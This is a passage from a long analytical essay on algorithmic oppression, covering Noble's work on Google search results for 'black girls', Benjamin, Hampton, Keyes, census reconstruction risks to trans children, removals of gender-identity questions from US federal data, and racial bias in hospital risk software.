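Noble wrote about her findings for *Bitch*, a feminist magazine, in 2012. About five months later, according to the excerpt in Time, Google changed its algorithm, and pornography stopped dominating the results for "black girls". She doesn't claim that her article caused the change. In *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*, the Reuters reporter Paresh Dave credits her 2013 journal article, but by Noble's dates the change came a year earlier. Google made no official statement at the time. By 2020 the search returned nonprofit groups such as Black Girls Code, which teaches girls to program.

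Searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned pornography after the 2012 change, which is central to Noble's claim that such results are not glitches. Calling a result a glitch implies that one part of an otherwise sound system briefly failed. Noble thought the failures recurred too regularly to be glitches, and she called algorithmic oppression "fundamental to the operating system of the web".

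Later tests support the point about recurrence. In July 2020 The Markup typed "Black girls" into Google's tool for helping advertisers choose search terms. The tool offered 435 suggestions, and Google's filter marked 203 of them as adult. Many of the other 232 also led to pornography. The tool also returned mostly pornographic terms for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls", but nothing for "White girls". Google said its filter had not worked as intended, and it blocked suggestions for terms that combined a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". It did not explain why the white terms had returned nothing.

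The tool also returned mainly pornographic terms for "Black boys", "Latino boys" and "Asian boys", and nothing for "White boys". An auditor who looked only at race would have seen most of the problem here. That fits the rest of Noble's argument better than it fits the claim that Black girls suffered something specific to them.

*Foreign beauties want to meet you* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022), a larger study, found a pattern in search advertising that involved both gender and nationality. The researchers combined 242 terms for nationalities, regions, ethnic groups and religions with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls". They ran the 1,694 resulting searches from servers in the United States and Ireland in July and August 2020. More than 80% of the advertisements appeared in searches about women, and over 90% linked to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. The most frequent advertisers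 offered women from Latin America, Africa, Asia and Russia. The study extended Noble's finding about American groups to women abroad whom Western men might want to marry.

The stereotype has also reappeared in generative AI. Researchers use the word "adultification" for the presumption that Black girls are older, more sexual and more to blame than white girls of the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, asked language models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature" and "defiant". Six of seven models rated Black girls higher than white girls, and one of Meta's models averaged 4.83 for Black girls and 3.10 for white girls. Most of the models also rated Black girls higher on "kind" and "gentle", so part of the gap may come from a general tendency to rate Black girls higher, but the gap was larger for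 the adultifying traits.

The same tests weaken the stronger form of Noble's claim. GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than white girls on the adultifying traits. Human judges thought the Black girls looked older and were more revealingly dressed than the white girls in pictures from Meta's and Playground's image generators, but not in those from Stable Diffusion and FLUX. The failures affect the same groups often enough to make "glitch" a poor description. Yet some companies avoid them, and Google reduced them when it tried. In March 2022 the company told Dave that it had cut explicit results by 30% over a year in searches such as "latina teenager", using software that better identified which people wanted sexual material.

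### Benjamin's New Jim Code

Google's defence of its search engine relied on people trusting machines to be neutral. Noble recalled in Vogue Singapore that faculty members at her university shared this trust, telling her that algorithms were just maths and that maths couldn't be racist. She replied that people were encoding their values mathematically.

Ruha Benjamin made this trust the centre of *Race After Technology* (2019). She uses the term "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but are promoted and seen as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier time. The term joins computer code to Jim Crow, the laws that segregated Black Americans until the 1960s, and recalls *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's 2010 book on mass imprisonment. A job applicant rejected by a program has a harder time knowing whom to accuse than one rejected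 by a prejudiced manager, because the program produces a number that looks impartial and may be the company's property.

Some of the systems Benjamin describes discriminate openly and amplify a hierarchy on purpose. Others copy a hierarchy because their designers ignored it, as when Google Maps read "Malcolm X Boulevard" aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". Others are meant to help but extend control. Courts that release people with electronic ankle monitors may keep them out of jail, but the monitors turn their homes and neighbourhoods into places of surveillance.

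Benjamin's concept explains why a biased machine can be more dangerous than an equally biased person, but it doesn't establish that the machine is more biased. Human recruiters in the Kline experiment replied less often to applicants with distinctively Black names, and several recent language models showed no such penalty when Gao and colleagues tested them. A hiring program that inherits inequalities and is advertised as objective would fit Benjamin's description, but it could still discriminate less by name than the people it replaced. Comparing the two requires measuring the bias of both and asking which decision a rejected applicant can challenge.

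### Oppression as a cage

Noble and Benjamin write about particular technologies and the history behind them. Hampton (2021), in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*, starts from a theory of oppression and applies it to computing. She presented the paper at the fairness, accountability and transparency conference that had published *Gender Shades* three years earlier, and many of her criticisms concern the habits of people who attend that conference.

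She takes her account of oppression mainly from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared it to a birdcage in 1983. Someone who examines one wire can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it. They have to step back to see that the wires connect and together keep the bird in. Frye reserved the word "oppression" for barriers that are connected like this and confine a whole group. By that definition, a rich man who can't get a table at a restaurant isn't oppressed.

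Hampton adds that these barriers are lasting, operate through both institutions and personal dealings, and benefit somebody. Noble had applied "algorithmic oppression" mainly to women and people of colour. Hampton extends it to everyone confined by such barriers, including disabled, poor, queer and trans people. She also describes a double bind in which a system can harm a group either by failing to recognise it or by watching it too closely.

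In this picture, an error rate is a single wire. A company can reduce it, as Microsoft did with its gender classifier, and a Black woman may still face other barriers when she looks for work, housing or a doctor. The picture fits the shelters that Crenshaw studied, where a service that dealt with only the violent partner could not get a woman out of her situation. It fits less well with Collins's view that nearly everyone has some mixture of penalty and privilege. Hampton's list of those who benefit includes young, thin, non-disabled, Christian, affluent, straight, cis, white and male people, and almost every reader will belong to at least one of these groups.

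### Bias, intent and outcomes

Most computer scientists say "algorithmic bias". Hampton objects that the word "bias" makes the harm sound like an oversight by well-meaning people and directs attention to the program rather than the institution that uses it. Hampton also finds the word too mild, since it covers both a biased survey and a biased weapon, which affect people very differently.

*AI and Blackness*, another paper from the same year, offers some evidence that dehumanizing associations can remain after a system has been treated for bias. Dancy and Saucier (2021) examined ConceptNet, a public network of words and their relations that other AI systems draw on. Its makers had already applied a procedure to reduce racial and gender bias, but the term "black man" was still more closely related to words for less-than-human beings, while "white woman" was close to "woman" and related to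 several of the words for humans.

These results rest on very little data. The network recorded 41 relations for "white man", six for "black man" and none for "black woman", so the program had to estimate that last term's meaning from its spelling. Sparse entries may explain some of the numbers, but they don't explain all of them, because "white woman" had only nine relations and still came out close to "woman". The missing entry for Black women is also a finding, and a procedure that adjusts existing entries can't correct it.

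Hampton's claims about intent are hard to reconcile. She writes that intention matters less than what happens to people. But her main complaint about "bias" is that it hides intention, and she says that some affluent white men and their accomplices "very much intentionally" build AI to use against poor, trans and non-white people. If outcomes matter more, it is hard to see why it matters so much that the word "bias" makes them sound unintended.

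The claims are compatible if they answer separate questions. Whether a system does harm, and how much, depends on outcomes. Black women lost their jobs under the layoff rule at the St. Louis plant whether or not any manager wanted that. Who deserves blame, and what would make them stop, depends partly on what they intended or knew. An engineer who never noticed a fault may welcome an audit, but an agency that bought a tool to watch a neighbourhood might use the audit to make its surveillance more accurate.

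Hampton gives less support for her answer about blame. She points to autonomous weapons and to predictive policing, which uses police records to forecast crime, and argues that nothing about their effects is well-intentioned. She offers no documents or testimony about what the designers wanted. Her phrase "intentional byproduct of oppressive institutions" is also unclear, because people do not normally intend a byproduct.

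She could make her case without the claim about purpose, because harm can also come from neglect by people who know better. Google could perhaps plead ignorance in 2011, but not easily in 2020, when its advertising tool made the same connection its search engine had made nine years earlier. Noble argues without claiming purpose. In her 2013 article she declined to guess at the intentions of Google or its advertisers, and her book leaves open whether the company's conduct came from wilful neglect or from the profit in it. Either is bad enough to justify calling the harm more than a mistake, and a critic can use the dates to show that it was.

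### Diversity and the case of Timnit Gebru

Hampton argues that a popular remedy, hiring more people from the groups that the systems fail, will "not necessarily" solve the problem. Such hiring moves responsibility from the company to a few new employees, and the company can take credit for hiring them while ignoring what they say. A few hundred Black employees among tens of thousands can't change what a firm sells, and a Black engineer alone on a team may suffer for trying.

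Her main example is Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, including their environmental harm and the prejudices in their training text. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. She set conditions for staying. Google rejected them and said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored too much relevant research.

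Hampton treats the case as proof that passionate advocates inside a company can't rely on being heard. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio placed it in a longer history, describing a recurring "playbook" of abuse and misogynoir, the hostility that Black women in particular face. Whichever account of the departure is right, Google objected to a critical paper by one of its best-known Black researchers, and she was out of the company within weeks.

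A single case can show that hiring is not enough without showing that it achieves nothing, and Gebru's own career contains a counterexample to the stronger claim. She was working for Microsoft when *Gender Shades* exposed its product's failures on darker-skinned women, and the company had corrected most of those failures by the next audit. Public embarrassment probably helped, but the criticism came from someone the company employed.

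Noble is also more hopeful than Hampton. In the Time excerpt, she writes that pornographic results are no surprise when a company employs so few Black women. She taught engineering students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about the history of racial stereotypes, and they were stunned that nobody had mentioned it before. She wants engineers to learn this history and work with people trained in the social sciences and humanities.

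The disagreement is mostly about control. Hampton wants more money for Black, queer, trans and disabled scientists too, provided they pursue their own research agendas. A Black woman hired to improve a company's product can advise against releasing it, but somebody else decides. Hampton's argument is strongest when the advice conflicts most with the company's interests, as it did over Gebru's paper.

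### Standpoint theory

Hampton argues that people harmed by these systems should have more control because they know things about them that the designers don't. She writes that the white men who built search engines are not mothers of daughters who face racist and sexist violence, so they did not consider what it means for a search engine to make those daughters into sexual objects. She draws on Collins's argument that powerful institutions suppress the ideas of Black women intellectuals.

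Philosophers call this kind of view standpoint theory. It holds that a person's social position shapes what they know, and that people with little power often notice what more powerful people miss. Collins illustrated it with Black domestic workers, who saw the private lives of white families up close but were never part of those families. The families had no comparable view of the workers' homes and no practical need for one.

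Critics charge that the theory judges arguments by who makes them, and Hampton's wording leaves it open to this charge. She says white researchers are incapable of advancing fairness until they take up radical theory and practice, and she rejects reforms that come from "white male epistemology". A hostile reader could take this as permission to dismiss a proof because of the mathematician's race, even though the formulas for subgroup fairness give the same answer whoever does the calculation.

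Defenders such as the philosopher Sandra Harding reply that standpoint theory is about where good questions come from, and that any answer must still be tested against evidence. Noble began her research in earnest after she almost showed her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins the search results for "black girls". Buolamwini has said that a face detector failed to find her until she put on a white mask. Both supported their conclusions with evidence beyond their own experience. Noble published dated screenshots, and Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates that IBM and others could dispute. After Noble showed people where to look, reporters found the same pattern in Google's advertising tool.

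The defenders add that nobody is born with a standpoint. People reach one by thinking critically about their position, usually with others. Hampton's word "until" fits this version because it implies that white researchers can change. Her use of "situated knowledge" also fits. This is the historian of science Donna Haraway's idea that all researchers see from a particular position and should examine what it leads them to overlook. Hampton says explicitly that the answer is not to do away with science.

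The reply meets the charge but makes the theory more modest. If a standpoint takes work, being a Black woman does not guarantee that one has it, and people close to the same problem can disagree. Shambo and Noble both spoke about the representation of Black girls. One stressed the shortage of other material to index, and the other stressed communities that Google had failed to find. Their social positions don't settle which explanation is better. The philosopher Cassandra Pinnick has also complained that standpoint theorists offer little evidence that marginalised researchers produce better science in general. The examples from search and face analysis are suggestive, but they are famous successes, and nobody has counted the hunches that failed. These examples still give companies a good reason to ask the people a system harms what is wrong with it, and to let them help decide what to test.

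### From Black women's freedom to everyone's

Hampton concludes that algorithmic oppression can't end unless systemic oppression does. Programs learn from records that an unequal society produced. The people who decide what to build come mostly from the top of that society, and the institutions that buy the programs have the power to act on their output. A better program built and used by the same people would have the same effects, so she regards fairness equations as a distraction when the system they measure should not exist.

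This is plausible as a claim about the whole class of harms, but it is not true of every individual harm. The page that Noble saw in 2011 no longer appears, and removing it did not take a revolution. But after engineers repaired the search results, the same stereotype turned up in an advertising tool and then in language models that did not exist when Noble began. This recurrence over about fifteen years is what one would expect if Hampton's theory is right, but it is also consistent with a less sweeping explanation, that companies keep releasing products before testing how they represent Black girls.

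The Combahee argument is that Black women's freedom requires the end of every system of oppression, and Hampton extends it to computing. If we free "(trans) Black women" from algorithmic oppression, she writes, we free everybody from it.

The premise does not cover all thirteen forms of oppression she names, which include ableism, Islamophobia, anti-Semitism and ageism, and she says there are more. A Black trans woman need not be disabled, Muslim, Jewish or old. A state could stop harming Black trans women for being Black trans women and still use software to deny benefits to disabled white men.

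One way to repair the argument is to count every member of the group. Some Black trans women are disabled, some are Muslim and some are poor, so freeing all of them means dealing with the systems that oppress disabled, Muslim and poor people, at least where those systems affect them. The argument then covers many more kinds of oppression, but it still assumes that a system can't stop oppressing some people while continuing to oppress others. The Combahee members made that assumption openly when they said that freedom required destroying the systems of oppression.

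The assumption can easily fail for computer programs, because a programmer can write an exception for one group. In 2012, Google suppressed pornography in results for "black girls" but left it in the results for Latina and Asian girls, some of it for years. Hampton could answer that cleaner search results don't amount to liberation. But this defends the inference only by defining "free" to mean that every system of oppression has already ended, and the inference then doesn't help a reformer decide which program to deal with first.

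A more useful rule is to begin with people who face several systems of oppression at once, because a fix that works for them is likely to help many others. Hampton also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's statement that there is no hierarchy of oppressions. The rule is compatible with that statement as long as nobody treats one group's results as a test for all the others. An auditor who had checked only Black women in the résumé study by An and colleagues would have missed the penalty on Black men.

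## The queer argument against classification by data

To help first the people who face several systems of oppression, institutions need to know who those people are, and they usually find out by recording race, gender and other attributes. In *Counting the Countless*, a 2019 essay in the magazine Real Life, Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argues that this recording itself harms trans and queer people. A Seattle group for non-binary people had asked Keyes to speak about how trans and non-binary people could get involved in data science, and Keyes answered that the field was "a profound threat to queer existences".

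### Administrative violence

Keyes starts from the idea that trans lives are contextual, fluid and autonomous. Someone may live as a woman among friends and as a man at work, or may change over the years. Keyes thinks no fixed definition or test can settle who is trans, and that each person should decide for themselves.

Not every trans life fits all three of Keyes's terms. A trans man whose sense of himself has never changed may want every record to read "male". He would object to a wrong entry but not to the category itself. He still wants to decide the entry himself, so Keyes's argument is stronger when it rests on autonomy than on fluidity.

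Institutions take that decision away from people. Keyes describes this using a term from Dean Spade, a law professor who founded a group that gives free legal help to trans people who are poor or of colour. "Administrative violence" is the harm that institutions do when they force people into narrow gender categories before meeting their basic needs. In an interview with Society and Space, Spade gave the example of homeless shelters that separate men from women. A trans woman often has to choose between a men's shelter, where she is in great danger, and the street, where she risks assault and arrest.

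Keyes describes a trans person who wants to change the name and gender on a phone account. The phone company asks for a matching legal ID. The government will issue one only to someone who is officially trans, and the doctor who can certify this wants to see particular symptoms. After the customer satisfies all three, the phone account stops working because it is linked to a bank account under a name that no longer exists. Several offices now also have a record that the customer is trans.

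"Violence" here covers both a failed phone payment and a night in a dangerous shelter, which are very different harms. The word is as loose as "bias," which Hampton complained covers both a survey and a weapon. But with both the payment and the shelter, people can't simply refuse the category, because the institution will give them what they need only if they accept it.

### Counting, scale and decisions

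Keyes sees data science as an extension of these administrative systems and defines it as the quantitative analysis of large amounts of data for making decisions. Keyes finds a further problem in each part of this definition.

To count answers, an analyst has to sort them into groups. Keyes imagines a survey with a free-text box where people can describe their gender in any words they like. To compare the answers statistically, the analyst must still decide which phrases mean "trans woman", whether trans women go in with women or form a separate group, and whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together. The free-text box only moves the sorting to a later stage that respondents never see. However, if the analyst keeps the original answers and publishes the sorting rules, somebody else can sort the same answers differently.

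This loss of detail becomes dangerous because data scientists want records that cover as many people, places and years as possible in one standard format, and companies and governments use those records to decide how to treat people. Keyes ends with a harsher definition of data science, "the inhumane reduction of humanity down to what can be counted". Part of the reasoning behind it is a pun on "inhumane". Keyes writes that removing humanity from a system makes it inhumane by definition, but taking fallible officials out of a decision does not make the decision cruel, and people did the gatekeeping in the phone example.

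Scale changes how far a record spreads and how long it lasts. Someone who changes their name with a phone company, a bank and the government leaves a record of the old name with each. A background-check website can publish those records, and anyone who searches for the phone number will then find the person's former name.

For harms like this, Keyes borrows the term "data violence" from Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) extends Spade's idea from state offices to private companies, partly because governments regularly consult data that internet companies collect. In her historical cases, American officials took special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee that prepared the way for their forced removal, and used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Population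 records in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands also helped the Nazis find Jewish and Romani people. Better data would not have helped the people in those records, because the records endangered them by being accurate.

Hoffmann also criticises "inclusion" as a remedy. Companies that promise to include more people can apologise and improve their products without giving up any control over them. In one case she cites, low-wage workers were paid to secretly photograph homeless people to diversify a collection of faces.

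Keyes makes the same point in the Real Life essay about health insurers that track what customers buy and charge less to those who eat well. A customer of a large grocery chain has a full record. Keyes shopped at a corner shop in Seattle and ate at a fried chicken restaurant about once a month. If the insurer could not see the corner shop's sales, its records would show Keyes eating only one fried chicken meal a month, and it would probably raise the premium. Keyes thinks people with such gaps in their records are disproportionately poor, immigrants or people of colour, and expects the insurer to respond to this complaint by installing a sensor in the corner shop too.

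This is the double bind that Hampton describes, applied to groceries. Customers either pay more because the insurer can't see them or live under surveillance. But the sensor is Keyes's prediction of what such a company would do, and the essay doesn't report that any company has done it.

### Whether data science can change

Keyes concludes that nobody can reform these systems, for two reasons taken from Spade. First, reform tends to help the people who already came closest to fitting in. A third gender option on ID cards, for example, is useful to those who can afford a new card and can risk the state's attention. Second, reform makes a system look legitimate. A state that offers three genders on its cards still decides which genders exist. Keyes applies both reasons to attempts to make face recognition work equally well for everyone.

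Spade gives the example of people who respond to violence against trans prisoners by proposing special prisons for them. This would turn a complaint about prisons into a reason to build more.

These risks are real, but they don't fully support Keyes's conclusion. Keyes writes that data science "as currently constituted" reduces people in order to control them. If sorting people into groups causes the damage, no kind of data science could avoid it. Yet Keyes ends the essay by calling for a "radical data science", in which people would control their own data, information would stay in its context, and nobody would suffer for staying out. If the damage instead comes from who controls the data and what happens to those who refuse, people can change both gradually. A law that let people erase a former name from company records would be a step, as would a ban on charging customers more when their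 data is missing.

Keyes could call such laws a rebuilding and use "reform" only for extra boxes and sensors. That would be consistent, but the argument would then not apply to many practical reforms. Keyes admits to still working out how to reach a radical data science.

Spade is more flexible than the essay suggests. He told *Society and Space* that he accepts legal reform as a tactic but not as a goal. He wants campaigners to ask whether a reform brings real relief, whether it helps only people with privileges such as a job or lawful immigration status, and whether it expands a system they want to dismantle. These questions distinguish between reforms that a general refusal would treat alike. For example, the sensor in the corner shop expands the tracking, while a ban on penalties for missing data limits how insurers can use it.

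Keyes also claims that data science responds to criticism only by extending surveillance, and this is too strong. IBM, for example, left the face recognition market. The US Census Bureau responded to a privacy risk by publishing less exact figures, and Keyes later helped show how much this change protected trans children.

### The case for being counted

Staying out of the data also has drawbacks. Kevin Guyan, a researcher who took part in designing the recent British censuses, calls the choice a "data dilemma". He notes in *Queer Data* that the 2021 and 2022 censuses were the first in the UK to cover sexual orientation and gender identity, or in Scotland trans status. He accepts that such questions flatten people's experiences and leave some lives out. But under the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must publish information showing how they meet their duties on nine characteristics,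 including gender reassignment. If a council has no figures on trans residents, neither it nor the residents can use official data to show whether it serves them fairly.

Guyan proposes that LGBTQ people take control of data about themselves, and that researchers examine categories such as "heterosexual" as critically as they examine "trans". He and Keyes have similar goals but disagree about whether to take part in data systems before those goals are met. Guyan's later book, *Rainbow Trap* (2025), concentrates on the harms of taking part. The announcement of a talk on the book at King's College London describes the requirement to be classified as a trap that catches the people whom inclusion is supposed to help.

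Being counted does not guarantee help either. Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, told News Is Out (2024) that people who allocate resources want to see data, and summed this up as "What's counted counts". Another interviewee replied that even when trans people prove they exist, they don't get the resources they need.

In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain how missing data affects algorithmic fairness. Most fairness tests compare groups, so they require knowing who belongs to each group. Data on sexual orientation and gender identity is often missing because some data collectors never think to ask, and others can't ask without endangering people or breaking privacy law. A third reason is that these identities may change over time and between settings, so Tomasev and colleagues consider them "fundamentally unmeasurable" in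 some cases, which is close to Keyes's premise.

They give a medical example of what a recorded attribute can reveal. Researchers built a model to identify patients who would benefit from HIV-prevention drugs. In a validation test, it caught 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because the records included sex. If the records don't show who is trans, nobody can calculate the same figure for trans patients. Software that guesses patients' gender identity from clinical notes would fill the gap, but it could out people who had never agreed to tell anyone.

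Tomasev and colleagues therefore look for methods that need no record of who is queer. One trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Training gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors, so a badly served minority should benefit even if nobody knows who belongs to it. Another searches details that the records do contain, such as postcodes, for clusters of errors, much as the Auditor does in the method of Kearns and colleagues.

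These methods avoid outing anyone, but nobody can check afterwards whether trans people gained from them. They can also reduce only those errors that show up as errors in the data. If the only labels are "male" and "female", a program that gives a non-binary person the label on their official documents counts as correct.

People who are not counted can sometimes still show discrimination. Tomasev and colleagues cite an experiment in which human graders scored résumés lower when they contained items associated with queerness than when the researchers removed those items. Like audits of language models that vary only the applicant's name, this test shows unequal treatment without recording any real person's identity. It works for decisions that a researcher can set up in pairs, but it can't show how many trans people are homeless or how often they are attacked. Answering those questions requires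 asking people.

### Finding trans children in the census

A government can also expose trans people without asking whether they are trans. The US census asks for each person's sex, and a parent may report a child as a boy in one census and a girl in the next. Keyes and Abraham Flaxman, a health researcher at the University of Washington, investigated whether an outsider could find such children in Texas, where families who seek medical care for a trans child may face accusations of child abuse.

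In Scientific American's *How Census Data Put Trans Children at Risk*, Keyes and Flaxman described how someone could use census tables to identify trans children. The Census Bureau publishes the number of residents by age, sex, race and ethnicity for each census block, a small area. The tables omit names, but a computer can use them together to reconstruct a list of individual residents that fits all the counts. An attacker makes such a list for two censuses, then looks for entries on the same block with the same race and ethnicity, ages ten years apart and different recorded sexes. A neighbour or an official who knows the block could then identify the person.

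Flaxman and Keyes (2025), in *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*, tested the method on a simulated population, so they exposed no real child. They began with the 3,095,857 Texans who were under 8 in the 2010 census. They assumed that 0.2% were trans and would have a different sex recorded in 2020, and that 23% would still live at the same address. That leaves 3,095,857 × 0.002 × 0.23 ≈ 1,424 children whom the attack could find. The number it did find depended on how the Bureau disguised its tables:

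| Protection | Trans children identified | Share of the 1,424 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 657 | 46% |
| Swapping in 2010 and 2020 | 605 | 42% |
| Swapping in 2010, random noise in 2020 | 194 | 14% |

Swapping, which the Bureau used in 2010, exchanges the locations of some records, here 5% of them. It protected hardly anyone in the simulation. For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error to the counts. In Keyes and Flaxman's example, a county with 16,147 Native American residents might appear in the tables with 16,171. They conclude that the 2020 settings gave the most protection possible against this attack.

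The totals depend on the assumptions. If half as many children were trans, the attack would find about half as many. An attacker would also get false matches, for instance when a family with a boy moves out and a family with a girl of the right age moves in. In a state that investigates parents, a false match can do serious harm too.

Statisticians also disagree about how well reconstruction works. Researchers at the Census Bureau had claimed they could rebuild the 2010 records and use them to re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar objected that a practically infinite number of lists fit the same tables, and that each would attach different identities to the entries. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) nevertheless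 concluded that outsiders could accurately convert the tables back into individual records. If Muralidhar is right, an attacker in Texas would miss more children and wrongly accuse more families.

In 2019, *Counting the Countless* advised readers to refuse to take part in data systems whenever possible, which seems to conflict with Keyes's later work on the census. Three years later, in Scientific American, Keyes and Flaxman wrote that everyone would benefit from census data and that the public must encourage the Bureau to keep improving its privacy methods. Spade's distinction between tactics and goals could reconcile the two positions, since the census will happen whether or not Keyes approves. But the tactic did a great deal of good in the simulation, where replacing swapping with noise in 2020 protected 411 more children.

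To estimate how many trans children were in danger, Keyes also relied partly on trans adults' answers to a government health survey. According to the National Academies workshop proceedings *2020 Census Data Products* (2023), the simulation drew on the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. Since 2014 that survey has included a question on whether people consider themselves transgender.

The privacy reform may not survive to the next census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise and swapping in new statistical products. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the Bureau may now use only coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages, or withhold figures as a last resort. The stated aim is accuracy, since noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less trustworthy. A conservative law group, America First Legal,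 had already sued over the 2020 method, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the statistical agencies' expertise.

The ban does not by itself expose anyone. The 2020 tables keep their noise, and in the Texas simulation, noise in one of the two censuses defeated most of the attack. That noise would therefore still hinder someone comparing 2020 with 2030, but there might be no such obstacle to comparing 2030 with 2040. Coarse enough tables would also hide trans children, but they would give less detail about small areas and small groups. The Bureau plans to release a sample of its new approach in mid-2027.

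### When the United States stopped asking

The United States government recently stopped counting trans people. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump issued an order declaring that the federal government would not recognise transgender, non-binary or intersex identities. In *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, Bouton and Redfield (2026) traced what agencies did over the following year. They work at the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, that favours collecting data on sexual orientation and gender identity, but their evidence is mostly the government's own paperwork. They found direct proof for 344 of about 360 cases.

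The 360 collections include national surveys, disease monitoring, studies of government programmes and application forms. Some lost more than one question:

- 338 lost a question about gender identity.
- 62 lost sexual orientation, either as a question about the respondent or as a possible reason for an attack or unfair treatment. The president's order had not required this.
- 23 lost gender identity, sexual orientation or both from questions about the reasons for such incidents.

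Agencies usually kept asking about sex. In a national survey on drug use, officials deleted the question about gender identity and replaced a question about sex assigned at birth with "Are you male or female?" Trans respondents still have to choose one of the two answers, but researchers can no longer identify them or compare their drug use with anyone else's. In a survey of young people's tobacco use, officials replaced a list that included "gay or lesbian", "bisexual, pansexual, or queer" and "asexual" with two answers, "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual". Keyes described this loss of definition, and here respondents can no longer even record the difference.

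Agencies also withdrew information they had already collected. The Williams Institute's *Removal of data and research from federal government websites* reports that early in 2025 agencies took down data from two large health surveys, including the one Flaxman and Keyes had used, and that a court temporarily ordered them to restore it. Some agencies edited published reports to remove results on gender identity.

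Nobody has yet measured how these deletions affected trans people's health, income or safety. Bouton and Redfield counted questions, and the lost data would have been part of the evidence for any such effects. The direct effect is that researchers can't detect many inequalities that they could have detected in 2024.

The way agencies made the changes supports Keyes's distrust of reform. They classed 300 of them as "non-substantive", a label that lets an agency avoid public comment. Previous guidance had reserved it for insignificant changes. The State Department did invite comment on its plan to drop the "X" gender marker from passports, but went ahead even though only one of the 1,620 comments supported it. Trans people had gained this recognition from one administration and lost it under the next, as one might expect if the state ultimately decides which genders exist.

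The crime survey had a different outcome. In March 2025 the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked to delete a question about whether an offender had targeted the victim because of gender identity, and interviewers began skipping it while lawyers reviewed the plan. In May the bureau kept the question because the Hate Crimes Prevention Act of 2009 names gender identity and another law requires the bureau to report on hate crime. This is only one survey, but it suggests that a reform written into law can withstand a hostile government better than one that depends on an executive order.

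Even there, what officials can learn depends on which questions remain. If interviewers record why victims think they were attacked but not whether respondents are trans, officials can count hate crimes but can't work out whether trans people are attacked more often than others. In EDGE Media Network's *Sparse federal data on LGBTQs is threatened by recent Trump executive orders*, the Williams Institute scholar Ilan Meyer objected that no one can begin to discuss preventing violence against trans people without knowing that it happens.

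The government stopped counting trans people when it deleted anonymous survey questions that could have revealed discrimination, but this did not bring them the autonomy that Keyes wants. They still have to give a sex on the forms, and the government has sought records that could identify individual patients. The Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors, hospitals and clinics over gender-related care for minors. Ringrose, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Politics and the Weaponization of Personal Data*, report that at least one subpoena demanded patients' names, dates of birth, social security numbers and intake forms.

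The 2019 essay treats both kinds of data as parts of one threat, so it misses how much trans people can lose when only the anonymous kind disappears. But the census study shows that a promise of anonymity isn't enough, because a capable attacker may be able to reconstruct individual records from published totals. Keyes, a co-author of the article on the subpoenas, now holds both views. Ringrose and colleagues write that LGBTQ+ people badly need an accurate count, but that even well-meant data collection creates new means of surveillance.

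## Whether Hampton's cases show correctable errors or oppression

Trans people who must choose between going uncounted and being exposed are in what Hampton calls a double bind. She draws on Marilyn Frye's account of oppression, which uses the term for situations in which every option brings a penalty. Frye's example was young women, who face criticism whether or not they are sexually active. In Hampton's version, "there is always a violent outcome", whether data systems make oppressed people invisible, by failing to recognise or serve them, or hypervisible, by singling them out for surveillance and punishment.

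Hampton's main examples of invisibility are the face-labelling errors in *Gender Shades*, hospital software that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and a Twitter feature that cropped Black people out of pictures. Her main examples of hypervisibility are the software that welfare agencies use to screen poor families and the software that police use to decide where to patrol.

These examples suggest that the same groups suffer both harms. In a bind, escaping one harm would lead to the other. The examples don't yet show this, because different institutions run the systems, and a hospital doesn't bring a patient to the attention of the police by overlooking her. To find out whether escaping one harm does lead to the other, we have to look at what happened when somebody tried to correct each system.

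### Hospital software that mistook cost for illness

American hospitals and insurers offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Because this care is expensive, hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who needs it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used tool using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

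The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To simulate a fairer list, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

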